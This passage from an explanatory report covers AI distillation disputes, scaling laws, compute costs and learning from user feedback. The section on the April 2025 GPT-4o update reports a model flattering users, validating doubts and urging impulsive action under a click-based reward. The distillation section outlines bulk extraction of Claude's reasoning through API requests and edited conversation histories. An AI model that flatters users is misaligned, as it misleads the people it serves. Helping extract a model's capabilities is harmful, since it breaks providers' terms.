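The same process explains why the lag persists. Followers can only copy an advance once they know about it, and by then the leader is working on the next one. Chinese developers also have less computing power, which limits how many experiments they can run and how large a model they can train. A company with the best model in the world has a strong reason not to publish it, since customers will pay for access. An open developer that takes the lead has the same reason to stop publishing its best models. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign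 access to China's most advanced models.

### The distillation dispute

American companies say that trailing developers catch up partly by copying closed models, which they distil through the models' APIs. Companies and officials call this distillation "adversarial", or an attack, when the copier breaks the provider's terms and hides its identity.

Distillation is not always improper. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation of today's language models is commonly used to make artificial training data. Many people accept distillation by researchers who aren't building a competing product.

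In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities, and in particular its written reasoning, through large volumes of API requests. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, summarises the company's account:

- Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts.
- It stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which they could use to draw out the model's reasoning, and prevented its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.
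- It introduced a two-stage system to detect bulk extraction, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- These measures together cut the volume of reasoning tokens that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%.

Anthropic admitted that the defences cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers. It urged other American providers to adopt similar ones, because otherwise the copying would move to the least protected service.

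In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic among the companies that have reported such attacks. The House report says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this for its article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

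The House report says "much" of China's apparent progress rests on distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation speeds up progress at each stage of training and saves Chinese developers' scarce chips, because American data centres generate the data. Once one Chinese developer's model has gained an ability, others can distil that model freely.

These mechanisms are plausible, but we don't know how much of the improvement they explain. The number of banned accounts reflects how hard people tried, but it is weak evidence of how much their models improved. Z.ai's explanation for GLM-5.3 doesn't settle the question either, because the model's synthetic training data could include another model's answers. Moonshot had little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train K3.1 Pro on them and test the result, because it launched K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out.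 It could still have used earlier Claude models.

Distilled models may also be weaker than they look. In an April memo reported by ASIS, an association of security professionals, White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned of products that appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's failure at the hardest browser attacks. That would make sense if closed models refuse to write such attacks for most customers, since developers distilling those models could then collect few examples. But GLM-5.3 did well at similar tasks within months, so its developer, Z.ai, either found examples or didn't need them.

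Anthropic's new defences may provide better evidence. If copying Claude is a main reason for the short lag, open-weight models trained after October 2026 should fall further behind, unless their developers switch to copying another provider's models. K3.1 Pro came out too early to test this.

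## Why more compute makes better models

Chinese developers have fewer chips than their American rivals, which is a handicap because models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute on them. The pattern is clearest in pretraining, where a developer can estimate a model's final loss (how badly it predicts the next token, on average) before training it.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published the best-known formula for this. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to the losses:

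$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text can't always be predicted. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how large these two terms are and how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

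### A correction to the constants

DeepMind did not publish the results of the individual training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of them from a chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. When they refitted the formula, they got different constants.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best ratio of tokens to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
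| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | About 20 |

The DeepMind team confirmed that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which made the fit look even worse.

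The mistake barely affected the paper's advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two other methods, and both gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for their own large model. With the mistake corrected, the third method gives a similar ratio. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the chart again and also found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio barely changes even if the parameter counts are off by as much as 15%. The individual constants are less certain. For example, the standard error of $B$ is more than half of $B$.

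### What ten times the compute buys

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, that took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The corrected formula predicts a loss of

$$1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658}} = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

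With ten times the compute, a developer can multiply both the parameters and the tokens by √10, or about 3.16. The prediction becomes

$$1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211$$

Spending the whole increase on parameters would give 1.929, and spending it all on tokens would give 1.931, so splitting it is better. The next two tenfold increases achieve less:

| Compute, in FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall |
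|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten times as much compute as the one before but lowers the loss by about two-thirds as much. Every row is an extrapolation, because the largest model used to fit the formula had only 16 billion parameters.

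Few developers now follow the 20-to-1 ratio. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, trained on roughly 670 tokens per active parameter. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models for longer than the ratio recommends because small models are cheaper to run. Under the formula, a model a quarter of Chinchilla's size, trained on four times the tokens, would use the same training compute and end with a slightly higher loss, 1.994 instead of 1.974. It would need only a quarter of the arithmetic to produce each token.

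### Small falls in loss, large gains on tasks

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 3%, from 1.974 to 1.921, but small differences in loss can matter a great deal. Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, 1.3% above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

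Part of the explanation is that most of the loss is $E$, which no model can remove. Ten times as much compute cuts the part above $E$ by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. The average also includes many tokens that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word. If an improvement of 0.05 came entirely from one token in a hundred, the model would assign the correct token in each of those places about 150 times as much probability as before. Those tokens might be the ones that determine whether a calculation is correct.

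Long tasks magnify the effect. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task in 13% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in 37%. The formula doesn't predict which tasks models will get better at, or when.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers also spend compute on reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the returns follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers compared training methods by tracking how often a model solved problems it had not trained on, though of the same kind. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of each run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, to predict how the run would continue:

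$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. ($A$ and $B$ are unrelated to the constants in the pretraining formula.) Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million, so the last 900,000 GPU-hours add less than four percentage points.

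A developer in that position needs a higher ceiling, and the curve helps distinguish methods that raise the ceiling from those that only reach it sooner. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover this work, reports that model size mattered most. A large mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Pretraining a bigger model therefore also makes reinforcement learning more productive.

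It's less clear how far ahead such curves can predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that they fit past results very well, but that their forecasts in mathematics are reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and those for coding and planning are noisier. Reaching the flat top of the S often takes more compute than most researchers can afford, so a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, may fit just as well.

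Pretraining loss hardly reflects the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the gain.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more compute for each answer. Producing a token takes about $2N$ operations, a third of what training on one takes. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses

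$$2 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{5} \approx 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

About a billion such answers would take as much compute as the model's pretraining. Long reasoning on one hard problem therefore takes far less compute than training a larger model, but this may not hold for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

An OpenAI researcher says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that GPT-5.5 Pro uses more compute per answer than GPT-5.5 Thinking, which makes it slower but more likely to be right.

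If recent progress came mainly from ever longer reasoning, it would become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation. A reader's comment suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

### Experiments and AI researchers

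Before a large training run, a company tests many changes on smaller models, and a company with more chips can test more changes. AI agents now do some of this research, which takes compute to run both the agents and the experiments they design.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a loop in which better models do more research, which leads to better models. Davidson thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not cancelled the gain, though such a shortage could still come later. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each one still has to run on chips. The number of chips may therefore matter more as research labour becomes cheaper.

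OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*). He thinks a great many basic advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

### Better methods

Many of these experiments test ways to reach the same ability with less compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much such methods improved between 2019 and 2025. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training procedures reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about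 44 in six years.

Those runs were about a millionth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and Patel and Han warn against applying the result directly to large models. A small model can store little, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large one does. They also think the main benefit of better designs was making larger runs possible, rather than improving efficiency. Many of these designs kept training from breaking down or running out of memory.

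A more efficient method helps followers and leaders differently. If it halves the compute needed to reach any given loss, a follower can match last year's best model at half the price. This is one reason Moonshot AI could come close to GPT-5 with far less compute. But a leader that learns the same method and keeps its budget gets a result that would previously have taken twice the compute, so it moves ahead again.

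Some methods favour the leader because they save more compute in larger runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most new compute into larger models, whereas Chinchilla later recommended an even split between model size and training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that switching to Chinchilla's advice cut the compute needed 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. According to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some methods even do harm in small runs. A developer that can run only small tests could easily reject a method that would have helped in a large run.

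### OpenAI's loss since 2022

Companies rarely publish their models' losses. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, partly to propose that developers agree on common limits. The measure is log-perplexity (another name for average loss) on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from 杨's summary. The middle column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

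| Loss | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that he expects but can't specify |

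These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's. They are much lower because the models were predicting code, which is more regular than ordinary text.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

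This need not contradict the scaling formula, because the formula takes compute as its input and OpenAI's chart shows only dates. Under the formula, the loss falls more and more slowly if compute grows steadily. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power all at once.

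A rough calculation supports gw. In the formula, the loss falls at a speed proportional to the number of times compute doubles per year. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year before 2026, making the loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone would require compute to grow about 16,000-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 17-fold growth would be enough. Better methods would reduce either figure. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wants to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates, which would largely settle the matter.

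There are doubts about the data too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed its list of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend is an artefact of the measurement. Anthropic's figures make that somewhat less likely. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less dramatic, partly because the loss had not levelled off beforehand.

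General capability indexes show no matching change in trend in early 2026. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, so scores can rise while the loss stays flat, and they need not jump when the loss drops.

### Is scale still the main cause?

OpenAI's record is strong evidence that most of its progress from 2023 to 2025 did not come from larger pretraining runs. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits the gains of that period to post-training and reasoning.

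The timing of faster progress also suggests this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes that change to OpenAI alone. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, when nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning arrived within months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, built from a test that allows only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration.

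In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate the effect of pretraining from other sources of progress. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models.

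Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a lot of compute, so none of this shows that compute has stopped mattering. A 2025 comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 had almost caught up with pretraining in scale. The 2026 results also favour scale, since OpenAI's largest advances in mathematics came after its pretraining loss began to fall again. The evidence suggests that pretraining compute alone is not a reliable measure of ability, but not that a developer could lead with much less total compute.

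### What the largest runs cost

The leading developers rarely disclose the compute or cost of their largest runs, so current figures are estimates. The table assumes that each chip runs at Meta's speed of 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2.20 an hour, Spheron's 2026 price for an H100. For DeepSeek-V3, it uses the chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

| Run | Training compute | Chip-hours | Rent |
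|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 million | $6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 26 million | $58 million |
| Any run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $150 million |
| Largest run in December 2026 (projection) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 880 million | $1.9 billion |

The projection starts from Grok 3, which passed 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and assumes that compute has kept doubling every six months. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Grok 3 may have used well over 10²⁶ FLOP, which would raise the figure. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, which would lower the cost. The rental cost excludes salaries, failed runs and experiments.

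Finishing the projected run in 100 days would take about 370,000 chips working at once. Patel and Han also write about training across hundreds of thousands of chips. Very few companies own that many, and no university does. At constant prices, two more years of the same growth would raise the rent 16-fold, to about $30 billion, so either growth has to slow or each FLOP has to become much cheaper.

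Smaller developers can still train good models. With $58 million, the price of renting the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B's training run, a company using 2026 methods should be able to train a much better model. The projected largest run would cost more than 30 times as much.

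## What a large user base adds

Few companies could pay for a training run costing billions of dollars without a great many customers. Customers also improve models in ways that have nothing to do with money. There are four main routes from users to a better model:

- Data: the developer trains the model on people's conversations.
- Reward: the developer scores the model's answers by how people rate them or what they do next.
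- Discovery: people run into faults that testers missed, and find uses nobody planned.
- Revenue: subscriptions, API fees and advertising pay for chips and staff.

A developer can have some of these without the others. If a bank forbids the developer to train on the bank's data, the developer still earns revenue from the bank and hears its complaints.

### From a conversation to a training example

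Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to make a habit of drawing every day. The answer is vague, so they reply, "Can you give me some numbers?" That reply shows what was wrong with the answer, but a developer must do several things before a model can learn from it.

The developer first has to check whether it may use the conversation. Under its terms in late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, but by default it did not train on data from its business products or API. That autumn, Anthropic began asking its consumer users whether it could train on their chats, and kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. This did not apply to its business and API customers. Much of the most skilled professional work therefore never becomes training data. Researchers have to get consent in other ways. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025),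 in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, explain that people who contributed to WildChat, a public collection of conversations, got free use of GPT models in exchange for their logs.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the remaining steps. The researchers, most of them at Meta, started with WildChat's roughly one million conversations. They filtered out prompts written for the image generator Midjourney, and users with too little history or feedback. A company would also want to remove personal details at this stage, because models can memorise them.

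GPT-4o then labelled every message. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% asked again with some feedback, like the reply about drawing, 5% asked again without adding anything, and 1% expressed praise.

When a user's message contained feedback, a model rewrote its earlier answer to address it. The rewrite and the original became a pair for preference training, unless a separate scoring model rated the rewrite lower. Each pair came with a summary of the user's preferences, drawn from their other conversations.

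To test the result, the researchers held back the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model then compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer.

| Model | Comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |
| The same model, also given the user summary when answering | 54.9% |

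Training on the rewrites made with feedback added 19.5 points, but 13.8 of those could be gained without the feedback, so the users' own words account for about 6 points. Their words made even less difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of following instructions. A model trained with a reward tailored to each user scored 77.9%, and one trained with a reward that ignored the user scored 77.0%.

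Jin and colleagues also found that the model gained 23.4 points on the user test with quality filtering, but only 2.5 without it. Variety helped too, since conversations from 1,268 people improved the model more than the same amount of data from ten. In a separate experiment, where simulated rather than real users pointed out mistakes, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

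### Learning from accepted code suggestions

A developer doesn't have to interpret what people write if their behaviour already gives a clear signal. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor bases a reward on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion.

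In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when $p$ is lower. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

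This kind of training needs fresh data. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, and the old acceptances and rejections no longer show how people would respond to them. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their decisions and trains again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per round if traffic were spread evenly through the day. A rival with a thousandth of the traffic would need two to three months to collect as many.

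The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell by about 30%. The model had mainly become better at choosing when to make a suggestion, which is valuable in an editor but isn't evidence that it could solve harder problems.

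A programmer may also accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* uses a stricter measure, the number of accepted characters that programmers keep. A new completion model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

### Noisy feedback

Feedback in conversation is harder to use. Liu and colleagues studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats from a website where people compare chatbots. They found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people praised models for answering requests the models should have refused. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would reward some of those answers too.

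The researchers then tried using complaints to train models. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers and trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of them at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. These are the results for training on WildChat conversations. The two benchmarks use different scales.

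| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Taking the complaint into account helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones, possibly because WildBench's requests are already clear and a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely. With LMSYS conversations, Mistral didn't benefit on the short questions either.

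Poor labels may explain part of the noise. When GPT-4o-mini labeled every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of those containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The Meta researchers also filtered their rewrites and trained on pairs of better and worse answers, whereas Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for the experiments in the table. The two studies are therefore compatible. Feedback can help, but only after a lot of processing. The question is still open. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users provide information language models can't supply themselves.

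### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had far more feedback than any of these researchers, but the feedback still misled the company. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

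A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A small shift in weighting can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward puts a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the reward from users' clicks puts it 2 points above. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher.

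The update passed OpenAI's usual tests, none of which measured flattery. A small group of users also tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers.

By Sunday, 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then added tests for flattery and promised to block future releases with behaviour problems, even if users rated them well.

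### Rare faults and new uses

Users helped cause the fault in GPT-4o, but they also helped expose it within days. A large user base is especially useful for finding rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of producing it. A billion conversations would produce it about 10,000 times, though someone would still have to notice the fault and report it.

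Users also show developers what a product is for. OpenAI said in 2025 that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. The company had not focused primarily on this use, but decided to make it a bigger part of its safety work.

### Users and revenue in 2026

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, or at most about a dollar per weekly user. OpenAI's total revenue was far higher, at $10 billion for the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) says annualized revenue had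 not grown in two months.

Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and developers, had more revenue. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). That was more than the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of the year (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). Still, its growth was slowing (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

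Much of this money goes into computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion of short-term compute turned a second-quarter profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. That is about 2.6 times the projected rent for the largest training run in December 2026, though some of the compute presumably served customers instead of training models. Anthropic had also committed to $895.4 billion of compute, more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it is relying on much more growth.

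### Do more users bring better data, and better data more users?

Many people argue that the leading company will keep pulling further ahead, because more users give it better data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. *Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, discusses seven factors that determine whether customer data gives a company a lasting advantage. The last column of the table applies them to language models.

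| The advantage is stronger if... | Hagiu and Wright's example | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data adds a lot of value | Recommendations matter much more to TikTok than to a smart TV | It helps with tone and code completion, probably less with maths |
| More data keeps helping | A smart thermostat soon learns its owner's preferences | Common requests need little data, rare ones more |
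| Data stays useful | Rare hazards remain relevant to self-driving cars | Feedback on an old model's answers loses value |
| The leader still has a lot to learn | A newcomer with a better algorithm can win despite having less data | Better training methods can make up for fewer conversations |
| Rivals can't copy the improvement | Visible software features are easy to copy | Rivals can distil a model through its API |
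| Rivals can't get similar data | Makers of spam filters can buy data cheaply | Developers can hire people to write examples, or generate them |
| One customer's data helps the others | A thermostat's data mostly helps its owner | Training can help everyone, but a chatbot's memory helps one user |

Language models do worst on copying and on substitute data. Memory may still help a company keep its customers, because someone who leaves has to start again with a chatbot that knows nothing about them, but it gives new customers no reason to join. *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models both kinds of learning formally. *Data-enabled learning*, a later article by Hagiu and Wright, concludes that these effects usually lock customers in less than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone network.

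Web search offers a rare chance to measure how much user data helps. Google has about 90% of the market, so it receives far more searches than Microsoft's Bing. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) follows 43,991 new search terms in Bing's logs for a year and measures whether people clicked more often as Bing gathered data on each term.

More searches did help, but with diminishing returns. By the study's formula, the first 5,000 searches for a term raise the share of people who click on the top result by 6.1 percentage points, and the next 5,000 raise it by only about 0.6. The researchers estimate that access to all of Google's data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their simulation, Google's market share stayed at 88.9% when it had to share the data.

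Their field experiment, with 2,354 people in the US, suggests that habit and unfamiliarity matter more. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted. A third of those who switched chose to stay with Bing after the payments ended. Making Bing's results worse by reversing their order had no statistically significant effect on its market share.

Allcott and colleagues call the data-sharing simulation speculative because it rests on strong assumptions and on searches that were new to Bing. Search also differs from a language model, which can apply what it learns from one request to many others. But there is some evidence from the AI market against the strong version of the argument. Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter although ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind at release. *Rethinking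 Competition Regulation in Generative AI* (2025), from the Mercatus Center, argues that start-ups can beat technology giants that have much more user data, and that access to data is not currently a barrier to entry. The revenue loop is more plausible than the data loop, because every developer needs compute, which nobody can copy through an API.

### Training without users

Developers can also produce some of the training signal themselves, without customers, using maths problems, software tests and artificial environments like those Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. Even a company with millions of users may prefer this approach. GitHub, for example, built an automatic grader for its edit suggestions so that it could train on a much larger supply of unlabelled code.

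Language models can also play the part of users. *UserRL* (2025) describes eight training environments that use such simulated users. Models trained there also did well with other simulated users and, in some tests, with real people. But a simulated user can only make requests that its underlying model can generate, so this method is less likely than real users to reveal a new use, such as personal advice.

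Similarly, software tests show whether a program works, but not whether it is what the programmer wanted. Developers can fill that gap with their own staff's work, as Cursor did for CursorBench. Users matter most where nobody can write a reliable check, as with tone, and where the only real test is what a person does next.

### What publishers of open weights can see

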